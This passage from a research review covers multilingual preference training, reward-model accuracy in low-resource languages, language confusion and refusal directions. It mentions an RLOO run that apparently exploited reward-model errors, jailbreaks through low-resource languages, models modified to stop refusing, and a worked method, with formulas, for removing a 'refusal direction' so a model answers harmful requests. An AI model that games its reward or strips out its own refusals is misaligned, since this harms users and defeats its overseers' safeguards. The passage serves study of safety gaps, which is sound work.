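"RLHF Can Speak Many Languages" started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that had been pretrained and supervised fine-tuned in 23 languages but had not had preference training. The study trained it with offline DPO and online RLOO on four datasets. One had 50,000 examples in English, and another split 50,000 among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The other two covered all 23 languages, with 50,000 and 230,000 examples. The same reward model ranked the answers for DPO and scored new answers for RLOO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared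 each trained model with the original Aya on 200 general requests per language.

The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, because GPT-4 Turbo could declare a tie. After English-only DPO, for example, the model won 42.9% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 40.9%, a net gain of 2.0 points.

| Training data | Method | English | All 23 languages | Languages absent from the data |
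|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | DPO | 18.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| English, 50,000 | RLOO | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | DPO | 22.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | RLOO | 25.0 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | DPO | 8.0 | 9.9 | – |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | RLOO | 16.0 | 16.0 | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | DPO | 26.5 | 11.2 | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | RLOO | 18.0 | 16.4 | – |

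RLOO had a higher average than DPO with every set of data, and its gains were less skewed towards English. In three of the four DPO runs, the gain in English was more than 15 points above the 23-language average, while in the RLOO runs the difference was never more than 6.4 points. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the two English-only models directly, the DPO model won by 9.0 points in English, but the RLOO model won by 4.0 points across all 23 languages.

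The more effective method here was also more even across languages, although Lucas and colleagues argue that gaps between languages widen as alignment becomes more sophisticated. With five training languages, RLOO helped the 18 languages absent from the data slightly more than the five in it, whose average gain works out at about 16 points.

Dang and colleagues suggest that scoring new answers during training helps a model generalise beyond its training requests. But RLOO also had a learning rate ten times DPO's and a much smaller penalty for moving away from the starting model (β was 0.01, against 0.5 for DPO). The researchers tried several settings for each method, but RLOO's advantage could still come partly from changing the model more.

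Answer length is a less likely explanation. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, but on a separate summarisation test in 15 languages, the best RLOO model wrote shorter answers than the best DPO model (171 tokens on average against 234) and still gained far more over the original model (45.4 points against 19.2).

### What the averages hide

None of the 23 languages is low-resource by the NLLB definition, and Aya had already gone through SFT in all of them. The "absent" languages were therefore missing only from the preference data. A language like Hausa would have been missing from the SFT data too, so the 19.4-point gain in the absent languages doesn't show what would happen in Hausa. Win rates against the starting model also don't show whether the gap between languages closed.

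Not every language followed the average. In Dang and colleagues' runs with 230,000 examples, DPO's net gain was 26.5 points in English, but only 2.5 in Greek, 1.5 in Czech and 1.0 in Russian. In Spanish, the DPO-trained model lost to the original by 10.5 points. RLOO gained in all 23 languages, from 7.0 points in French to 36.0 in Hindi.

With only 200 requests, the margin of error for one language is about 13 points in either direction, so the Spanish loss and RLOO's small gain in French could both be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why RLOO produced gains in all 23 languages.

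Preference training barely changed average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, though these averages also hide losses in individual languages. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, RLOO lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points but Spanish accuracy by 6.8 points, from 45.2% to 38.4%.

### The run that got worse

The model trained with RLOO on 230,000 examples began to produce much worse answers after half a pass through the data. The table shows its results from before the decline, because Dang and colleagues reported the best saved version from each run. In every other run, the best version was the last.

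The researchers suspect that the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. If a reward model overrates certain bad answers, online training makes those answers more common, and scores keep rising while quality falls. Training on more requests in all 23 languages makes the model more likely to encounter such errors. Prompts in low-resource languages can get past the safeguards of language models, and because developers usually build reward models from language models, reward models may have similar weaknesses.

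This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. A test could have tracked the reward model's scores and an independent judge's verdicts in each language during training. Cohere's reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of rankings on average, so it was not obviously bad. In the xRLHF experiment by Shen and colleagues, by contrast, the reward model was no better than guessing in low-resource languages.

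### Training on a model's own answers

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, used the gap between languages to create training data. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer the same requests in English, Spanish, French, German and Russian, then translate its own answers. For a Russian request, the preferred answer was its English answer translated into Russian, and the rejected one was its original Russian answer. This gave them ranked pairs without human raters or a reward model.

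GPT-4 scored the original Russian answers 2.21 out of 10 and the translations from English 7.75. After one round of DPO, the model had a net gain of 61.5 points over the original in Russian and 15.3 in English. It also gained 32.2 points in Chinese, which was not in the training data. After two rounds, average accuracy on MGSM had risen by 13.9 points.

The weakest languages gained most, so this kind of preference training can narrow the gap between languages. However, part of the Russian gain may have come from the model learning to reply to Russian requests in Russian, which the original model often failed to do. Training on Russian answers would correct that whether or not the content of the answers improved. The method also requires a model that can translate. If its Hausa translations are poor, the "preferred" Hausa answer may be no better than the rejected one.

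The pairs also train the model toward nearly the opposite preference from those of Dang and colleagues, in which the translated answer usually ranked below one from a stronger multilingual model. Whether a translated answer makes a good example depends on what the model could have written without translating.

In *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), the model again supplied its own training data. It wrote 64 answers to each request in the language of the request, and a reward model scored them. DPO then trained the model to prefer the best answer over one that scored well below average. *CROCO* compared this method with SFT on translated examples, using two small models and seven European languages.

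SFT on all seven languages lowered every language's average score on a set of language and knowledge tests, by 3.8 to 11.3 points. DPO changed most scores by no more than 1.3 points, and its largest effect was a 3.6-point gain in Italian. On open-ended requests, the larger model, EuroLLM-9B, beat its starting point in all seven languages after DPO.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also trained EuroLLM-9B separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. In all four languages, the DPO-trained model gave better answers than the original model, although the reward model had learned only from English preferences. This is some of the best evidence that preference training can help in languages with little data, but all four are European languages written in the Latin script, and language models judged the answers.

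*CROCO* also includes a small test in which offline training did better than online training. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The researchers think online training amplified the reward model's biases, but they call the result only suggestive. The test covers one language, and the online version generated 16 answers per request instead of 64.

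The result doesn't necessarily conflict with RLOO's success in the earlier study. Dang and colleagues trained DPO on answers written by other models, while *CROCO*'s offline DPO used the model's own answers. When Zhang, Basirat and Elliott replaced these with answers from the smaller model, the benefit of DPO shrank. Learning from its own answers may therefore help a model more than getting scores during training. But the benefit may have shrunk only because the smaller model wrote worse answers, so the test is inconclusive.

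### Answers in the wrong language

Someone who asks a question in Hausa may not be able to use a good answer in English. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named this problem "language confusion" and tested for it in 15 languages. The table shows the share of answers in which every line was in the user's language.

| Model | Average | Spanish | German | Hindi | Arabic | Korean |
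|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat | 48.3% | 95.7% | 59.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 98.3% | 31.0% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Llama 3 almost never answered a Korean request entirely in Korean, but Llama 3.1 always did, so alignment training doesn't have to cause language confusion, the failure to answer entirely in the user's language. Marchisio and colleagues found more confusion in models trained mainly on English instructions, and *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that multilingual instruction tuning almost eliminated it in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

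English-only preference training can bring the problem back. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took two versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests, used DPO to teach them to refuse again, and tested them in 12 European languages. Their low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more digital text than Hausa.

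After English-only DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's attack success rate in the low-resource group fell from 59.0% to 3.3%. But it also replied in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70-billion-parameter model's attack success rate in the same group fell from 68.7% to 9.1%, and it still replied in the user's language nearly every time. On safety alone, the smaller model seems to have transferred its English training to other languages better, perhaps partly because it switched to English. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that forcing small models to reply in the user's language can make them less safe.

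Most safety tests count an English refusal as a success, even if the user wrote in another language and may not be able to read it. Some of the test requests are about suicide and self-harm, where a reply the user can't read offers no help. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was the safest of the other models in the study, with an attack success rate of at most 2%, and it almost always refused with the same short English sentence.

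Some tests could miss replies in the wrong language. Shen and colleagues translated every reply into English before judging it, so an English reply to a Hausa request may have counted as relevant in their following rate. Dang and colleagues instructed their judge to prefer answers in the right language, so their win rates are a better guide to what users receive.

Newer models have not solved the problem for low-resource languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) tested models' long-form writing in 141 languages, grouped into the six resource classes defined by Joshi and colleagues. All the models did well in high-resource languages, but in low-resource languages they replied in the requested language much less reliably. The models also reported support for languages they could not reliably identify, so speakers can't rely on a model's answer about whether it supports their language.

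Preference training can also reduce language confusion if the ranked pairs target it. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that teaching small models to prefer answers in a single language over mixed ones made them more consistent in the language they used, with no significant loss on a Korean knowledge test.

### Reasoning that drifts towards English

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a problem, such as a number in a maths exercise. This isn't RLHF, because no reward model scores the whole reply. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem, as RLOO does. If the reward covers only the final answer, reasoning in a language that the user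 doesn't know doesn't lower it.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) translated a set of school maths problems into five languages and trained small models on one language at a time. The table gives results for two multilingual models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion).

| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in that language before | Words in that language after |
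|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Japanese | 56.0% | 62.6% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama, Korean | 46.8% | 61.3% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Llama, Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

Llama switched almost entirely from reasoning in Ukrainian to reasoning in English, and Qwen did the same from Thai. This probably happens because a model sometimes reasons in English during training, solves more problems that way and gets more reward, which makes it more likely to use English again. Harder problems strengthen the effect. Qwen kept reasoning in Korean when it trained on easy problems, but Korean fell to 14.5% of its words on the same test when the training also included harder ones.

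Drift toward English varied by model as well as by language. The paper describes a steady gradient, with severe drift in the lower-resource languages and almost none in Chinese and Japanese. However, Llama still reasoned mostly in Thai and Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian, while OLMo 2, a model trained mainly on English, switched to English in all five languages, including Chinese and Japanese. Accuracy gains did not always depend on switching to English. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while still reasoning mostly in Thai, almost as much as the 17.1 points it gained in Ukrainian.

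After this change, the model solves more problems, but a Ukrainian student may no longer be able to follow its steps or see where it went wrong. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which presents a Greek reasoning model, argues that for such users the visible reasoning is part of the product and an English version is a defect. Before fine-tuning, that model did not reason in Greek on 72% of problems, even when instructed to. SFT alone was enough to make it reason in Greek.

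The final answer can also be in the wrong language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested models in eight languages, letting them reason in any language as long as they answered in the requested one. On the hardest problems, Phi-4-mini-reasoning gave fewer than 90% of its answers in the requested language for seven of the eight languages. Models without this kind of reasoning stayed comparatively consistent in their answer language as the problems got harder.

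Developers can reward models for reasoning in the user's language instead of English, but this lowers accuracy more in low-resource languages. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models in 11 languages with a reward for reasoning either in English or in the language of the problem. Reasoning in English was only 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate on average, depending on the model, but its advantage was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

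The same study found strong transfer between languages, as Dang and colleagues had found with RLOO. Training on English problems raised accuracy on the same kinds of tasks by 25.9 points in English and 17.3 in Swahili. Training on Swahili problems raised Swahili accuracy by 32.2 points, so speakers of low-resource languages still benefited most from data in their own language.

That data sometimes caused losses elsewhere. After training on Swahili or Telugu, the already post-trained versions of Qwen3 did far worse in other languages on tasks containing English text. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they used the same settings throughout, so better tuning might reduce these losses.

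A reward for using a language also has no effect if the model never uses it. Dobler and colleagues applied the reward for native-language reasoning only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial reasoning was in that language. For most of the already post-trained Qwen3 models, Chinese was the only language other than English that qualified. Swahili, Telugu and Bengali did not, so those models would first need some other training, such as SFT on examples of reasoning in those languages.

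## Can reward models tell good answers from bad in low-resource languages?

RLHF depends on a reward model's scores, so it could widen the gap between languages if the reward model scores answers less accurately in some of them. Shen and colleagues checked how often the multilingual reward model in their xRLHF experiment gave the better of two answers the higher score. It did so for 63.3% of pairs in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones; random guessing would get 50%. Adding contrasting examples to its training data raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

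### How a weak judge opens a gap

Suppose a model answers half of all harmful requests safely, whatever the language. It writes two answers to each request, the reward model picks one, and the model learns to answer in the same way. In a quarter of cases both answers are safe, and in another quarter both are dangerous, so the choice makes no difference. In the remaining half, one answer is safe and the other is dangerous. If the reward model picks the safe one with probability a, the share of safe answers among its picks is

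0.25 + 0.5a

The share of safe responses rises from 50% to about 56.7% with the accuracy that Shen and colleagues found in high-resource languages, but falls slightly to 49.7% with the low-resource accuracy. One round opens a gap of 7 points in a model that was equally safe in both groups.

More generally, if the safe share is p, one round changes it to p + p(1 − p)(2a − 1). The table shows the results of further rounds if the reward model's accuracy, a, stays the same.

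| Rounds of selection | Safe share at 63.3% accuracy | Safe share at 49.4% accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 49.7% | 7.0 points |
| 3 | 69.4% | 49.1% | 20.3 points |
| 5 | 80.0% | 48.5% | 31.5 points |

The slow decline in the third column is probably not meaningful, because 49.4% would be indistinguishable from 50% even with 1,000 test pairs. Shen and colleagues don't say how many they used. In this example, any accuracy above 50% would eventually bring the safe share close to 100%, so a reward model that is somewhat weaker in low-resource languages delays progress there, but one at chance level prevents it.

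In the real experiment, xRLHF raised the harmful rate even where the reward model did better than chance. This is possibly because researchers measure the reward model's accuracy on existing pairs of answers, whereas reinforcement learning applies it to new answers, which change during training. Gureja and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, even in English, a more accurate reward model does not necessarily lead to a better model after PPO.

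### Why optimising a bad score can do damage

A reward model with 50% accuracy does not necessarily give random scores. Even if its scores don't reflect the meaning of a Hausa answer, they may depend on features such as length. Suppose it gives longer answers higher scores, and the better answer is the longer one in exactly half of the test pairs. Its accuracy is then 50%, but training with it makes long answers more common. When a user asks how to break into a house, a list of methods is usually longer than a refusal, so this training makes the language model more dangerous.

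Even a reward model that does better than chance can mislead training, because the highest-scoring answer is often one that the model has overrated. If the quality of answers and the errors in their scores follow normal distributions, an accuracy of 63.3% means that the errors vary more than twice as much as the quality. When an answer scores far above the mean, on average about five-sixths of its advantage is due to error.

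The divergence penalty limits the damage by making it costly to move away from the SFT model. If training reaches the best possible value of the RLHF objective, the odds between two answers to the same request become

new odds = old odds × exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

where r₁ and r₂ are their scores and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to refuse the burglary question in Hausa or to list ways in, and the reward model wrongly scores the list 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, the list becomes 7.4 times as likely as the refusal. With β at 0.5, it becomes only 1.5 times as likely.

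However, a larger β also weakens the effect of correct scores, because the penalty limits how far the model moves whether or not the change is an improvement. Shen and colleagues' objective has one β for all ten languages, so a setting that lets the model improve in English also lets it follow the reward model's mistakes in Hausa. Reward model errors may also explain why one of Dang and colleagues' RLOO runs deteriorated.

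### Accuracy in 23 languages

In M-REWARDBENCH, Gureja and colleagues tested whether other reward models have the same weakness, using about 2,870 pairs of answers translated from English into 23 languages. They tested three kinds of reward model. Classifier reward models give each answer a score, as in the RLHF formula. Generative judges are language models that read both answers and choose one. Implicit reward models are language models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores.

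Average accuracy was about 3% lower than in English for generative judges and more than 8% lower for each of the other two kinds of reward model. The next table gives average accuracy by resource class, calculated from the published results for 23 reward models. The classes are those of Joshi and colleagues, in which 5 is the highest. The table leaves out Chinese because the benchmark assigns it to two classes.

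| Kind of reward model | Class 3 (such as Greek and Indonesian) | Class 4 (such as Hindi and Polish) | Class 5 (such as German and Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 68.4% | 68.7% | 69.8% |
| Classifier | 67.8% | 70.2% | 73.4% |
| Implicit | 61.6% | 62.8% | 65.3% |

Accuracy rises with language resources for all three kinds of reward model, but the difference between resource classes 3 and 5 is much larger for classifiers (5.6 points) than for generative judges (1.4 points). In the selection example, the two classifier accuracies would produce a gap of less than 3 points after one round, compared with 7 points for the accuracies from the xRLHF experiment.

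Resource class only roughly predicts an individual model's score. Tülu 2.5 13B, a classifier, scored 71.3% in Romanian and 69.0% in Ukrainian, but only 57.1% in Greek and 57.2% in Hebrew, which are in the same class as the first two. It scored 56.3% in Hindi, which is in a higher class. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge in the study, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the type of request. URM, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 20.8 points lower on ordinary chat in other languages than in English, but only 3.4 points lower on safety. The ten best reward models lost an average of 6.0 points on safety.

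Translation quality had a modest effect. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Shen and colleagues used a smaller NLLB model, and bad translations may reduce accuracy more in languages that model handles poorly.

Faulty labels can also lower measured accuracy. Before the researchers refined the benchmark, native speakers agreed with its preferred answers in 80.0% of sampled Spanish pairs, 84.1% of Hindi pairs and 86.7% of Indonesian pairs. Afterwards, agreement was between 94% and 98%. Shen and colleagues don't report a similar check, so faulty labels may explain some of their reward model's apparent errors.

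M-REWARDBENCH can neither confirm nor refute their low-resource result. NLLB classes all its languages as high-resource, and it has no language from sub-Saharan Africa.

### Learning from English preferences

A reward model may not need ranked answers in every language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found that a reward model trained in one language could improve a language model in another, sometimes more than a reward model trained in that other language did. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested this idea on Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained two small multilingual models on about 86,000 English preference pairs, then trained separate copies on machine translations of the same pairs.

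The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The last two columns break down the results of the version trained on English.

| Test language | Accuracy after training on translations | Accuracy after training on English | Chat pairs only | Safety pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 90.0% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 88.7% |
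| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 82.6% |

English training gave better average results in all four languages, as it did with the other model, Qwen2.5 3B. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because training on English changed the models' internal representations of text least, which left more of the base model's knowledge of other languages intact.

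But the English data was original text and the other data was machine-translated, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of translation. In Chinese, the advantage of English data came mainly from reasoning tasks, where accuracy was 79.3% with English data and 52.6% with translated data. On Chinese chat, accuracy was lower with English data (54.7%) than with translated data (68.7%).

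That last figure is close to chance, even though Chinese has an enormous amount of digital text. The same reward model scored 82.6% on Chinese safety pairs, so it must have been able to read Chinese. A reward model can therefore have near-chance accuracy on one set of pairs even when it knows the language.

Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to train a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It generated four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and they trained it on these pairs with DPO. Using the English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. The English reward model did at least as well as the target-language reward model in all four languages.

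### Four low-resource languages of India

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest check on the low-resource result. It tested two reward models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. The answer pairs were machine-translated from three English collections, including HH-RLHF, which Shen and colleagues also used. People then reviewed the translations.

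One example is a request for instructions on hotwiring cars. The larger reward model scored the safe answer higher than the unsafe one in English and Hindi. In Bodo, it scored the safe answer −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45, so training with these scores would have favoured the unsafe answer.

Accuracy averaged 52.7% across both models, all four languages and all three collections. With 700 pairs in each test, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, so 14 of the 24 results are indistinguishable from guessing. Eight were better than chance and two were worse.

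The researchers then tried to improve the scores without retraining the reward models. Their method, RELIC, puts labelled examples of good and bad answers in front of the answer to be scored. The examples come from better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, and the researchers trained a separate search model to choose them. The table shows the larger reward model's accuracy on two of the collections.

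| Language | PKU-SafeRLHF, no examples | PKU-SafeRLHF, RELIC | HH-RLHF, no examples | HH-RLHF, RELIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 64.3% | 50.3% | 62.9% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 67.9% | 61.0% | 66.3% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 62.8% | 59.3% | 68.3% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 77.7% | 50.1% | 67.4% |

Even without examples, one reward model's accuracy in Santali was well below chance on one collection and well above it on the other, so a single figure for a language can be misleading. The paper gives no accuracy for English or Hindi on the same pairs, which would have shown how much of the weakness was due to language. Its plots show a clear separation between the scores of safe and unsafe answers in those two languages, though.

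RELIC raised the average over all 24 tests to 65.0%, which suggests that the reward models already contained some usable information about these languages. But part of the gain may have come from the search model, which was trained on 1,000 labelled examples in each low-resource language to find context that raised the scores of good answers and lowered those of bad ones. At test time, it chose context for each answer separately, so it could have improved accuracy by distinguishing good answers from bad and giving the good ones favourable context. Ghosal and colleagues did not use the improved scores to train a language model, so the effect on RLHF is unknown.

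### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

Accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model's scores are comparable between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared scores across the M-REWARDBENCH languages and English. It tested four reward models and four generative judges, and both kinds tended to give the same content higher scores in languages with less text. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its average score was −0.81.

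A safety filter that uses the same cut-off score for every language can be less strict in some of them, even when the reward model ranks answers well in each. Ghosal and colleagues tested a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But when Zhou and colleagues applied a single cut-off score, 67% of the Ukrainian answers passed, compared with 23% of the English ones.

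The effect on RLHF is less certain. The formula for the new odds uses only the difference in score between two answers to the same request, so a bonus shared by all Ukrainian answers cancels out. The bonus would matter if the model could raise its score by answering in a different language. Zhou and colleagues warn that RLHF could encourage this, but they didn't test it, since they translated each request along with its answers and did no reinforcement learning.

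The reward models gave higher scores to text that their base models found harder to predict. This doesn't fully explain the bias, because language still affected the scores after the researchers accounted for predictability. Translation may also have contributed. Most of the benchmark is machine-translated, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as professionally translated by humans.

### African languages

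Akinode and colleagues ran a related test in six African languages, using language-model judges that label single replies instead of reward models that rank pairs. They had three native speakers label replies to 50 harmful prompts for each model and language, then compared the majority verdict with the judges' verdicts. Agreement was lowest in Amharic, which has more resources than several of the other languages. The researchers suggest that its Ge'ez script creates a separate difficulty. Tülu 2.5's low scores in Greek, Hebrew and Hindi fit that idea but don't prove that script is the cause.

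Researchers often use language-model judges without enough checking. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention these judges, but only 33 that focus on multilingual or low-resource settings. It found that researchers in those 33 papers tended to trust the judges too much and to rely on just one. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing the choice of judge separately in each language.

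### A general failure or one weak model?

The two reward models in *RELIC* came from different developers than Shen and colleagues' model and used newer base models, but they too were often no more accurate than chance. Bad translations in the training data may have harmed Shen and colleagues' model, but they are a less likely explanation for the other two, because developers train most open reward models on preferences in high-resource languages.

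The failure isn't universal either. Some of the *RELIC* results were around 60% even without examples. The near-chance averages come from reward models with at most 8 billion parameters, built on base models from 2024 or earlier. They cover nine languages, five in the xRLHF experiment and four in *RELIC*.

In well-resourced languages, newer reward models are more accurate than older ones. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott report that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 88.2% on M-REWARDBENCH, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo in the benchmark's original study. It was trained on English preferences alone, starting from a multilingual base model. In the selection example, that accuracy would raise the safe share from 50% to 69.1% in one round.

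The researchers did not measure this reward model's accuracy in Galician, Irish, Maltese or Welsh, but EuroLLM-9B's gains in those languages suggest that the reward model ranked answers better than chance. Its M-REWARDBENCH average is little evidence of its accuracy in Bodo or Igbo.

The evidence shows that reward models can fail completely in languages their base models barely know, but not that alignment training is futile in low-resource languages. A good average across better-resourced languages doesn't rule out such a failure. Developers can test for it before they start RLHF, and 700 preference pairs checked by native speakers would be enough to distinguish 49.4% accuracy from 63.3%.

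## Does the gap begin in pretraining?

Reward models perform worst in languages where their base models are very weak, which suggests that the gap begins before alignment training. Many researchers hold the broader view that too little pretraining text leaves a model weak in a language and alignment training then exposes the weakness. This is probably part of the explanation, but in the only attempt to test it directly, the safety gap did not change. Studies of models' hidden states also suggest that some models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages but still answer the harmful ones.

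### A weakness that the base model does not show

Shen and colleagues drew the idea from their Llama 2 results. The base model had almost no safety gap, but one appeared after alignment on balanced data. The base model already had a gap in how often it followed instructions.

Pretraining could still cause the safety gap even though the first result shows no such gap in the base model, because a base model hasn't learned to refuse in any language. Suppose it has processed thousands of English discussions of burglary and almost none in Hausa. Before safety training, it may list ways to break into a neighbour's house in both languages. Safety training then teaches it to decline such requests. In English, it also refuses new wordings, because it already connects them with burglary, but in Hausa it may learn to refuse only the sentences in the training data.

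The small gap in the base model therefore fits the idea, but fits rival explanations equally well. For example, if poor translations in the alignment data caused the gap, the base model wouldn't have one either. A measure of how well the base model understands each language would be more informative. The instruction-following rate comes closest, but it doesn't cleanly measure comprehension in a base model.

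Shen and colleagues wrote that the safety gap "possibly" originates in pretraining. Later work is often less cautious. For example, the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* treats it as established that alignment mainly improves safety in languages with plenty of pretraining text.

### The ALMA test

Researchers can test this idea directly by giving a model more pretraining in other languages and then repeating the alignment training. Shen and colleagues did this by applying the same xSFT to Llama 2 and to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual translation data.

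| | Llama 2 with xSFT | ALMA with xSFT | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate, high-resource | 57.4% | 55.0% | −2.4 |
| Harmful rate, low-resource | 70.6% | 68.2% | −2.4 |
| **Gap in harmful rate (points)** | **13.2** | **13.2** | **0** |
| Following rate, high-resource | 37.8% | 40.0% | +2.2 |
| Following rate, low-resource | 28.2% | 29.8% | +1.6 |
| **Gap in following rate (points)** | **9.6** | **10.2** | **+0.6** |

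Shen and colleagues conclude that more low-resource text in pretraining can ease both problems to some extent. ALMA did slightly better in both groups of languages. But if a shortage of text causes the gap, extra text should help low-resource languages more. Instead, the harmful rate fell by the same 2.4 points in both groups, and the gap in following rates grew slightly.

The test doesn't refute the idea either. Shen and colleagues say that ALMA's training used Flores-200, a collection of translations that includes low-resource languages, but they don't show how much Mongolian, Kamba, Igbo, Hausa or Urdu the training included, if any. The differences are also small for a study without margins of error.

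A better experiment would add a large amount of Hausa text but no Igbo text to pretraining, then repeat the same xSFT. If scarce text is the cause, the harmful rate should fall further in Hausa than in Igbo.

### How researchers find a refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside finished models. A language model processes a request in layers, and each layer produces a hidden state for every token, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. Hidden states can be treated as points in a space with one dimension per number. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in this space largely controls whether a chat model refuses an English request.

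Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, describe how to find this direction. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the hidden states just before the answer begins, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

They do this at every layer and at several token positions, then keep the version of r whose removal reduces refusals most. To remove it, they subtract from each hidden state, x, the part that lies along r:

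x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and x · r̂ is the request's score along that direction. Adding a multiple of r instead makes the model more likely to refuse.

For example, suppose a model's hidden states each contain only two numbers, and harmful English requests average (5, 1) while harmless ones average (1, 1). Then r is (4, 0), and a request's score is its first number. If the burglary question is at (5, 2), removing the direction moves it to (0, 2), which erases the signal that made the model refuse.

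In Hausa, two faults could prevent a refusal. Harmful and harmless requests might both score about 1, so that the model can't tell them apart along this direction. This would suggest that the model needs to learn more about Hausa. Or harmful requests might score 2.5 and harmless ones −1, so that the two are easy to tell apart but 2.5 is too low to trigger a refusal. In that case, the model would seem to have learned enough about Hausa, but alignment training wouldn't have connected this knowledge to refusing.

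### Does one direction work in every language?

Wang and colleagues machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction found in English made models answer many more harmful requests in every language. Directions found in German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well, and the directions from different languages were nearly parallel. They conclude that the direction is universal among languages in which a model already refuses reliably.

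Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, was the exception. Gemma 2 9B failed to refuse 56.6% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English. Adding the English direction reduced this failure rate to zero in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* The table gives results for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The resource classes are those of Joshi and colleagues. The middle columns show the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse. The last column is a silhouette score, which measures how well harmful and harmless requests form separate groups. It runs from −1 to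 1, and higher scores mean clearer separation.

| Language | Resource class | Not refused | English direction removed | English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.356 |
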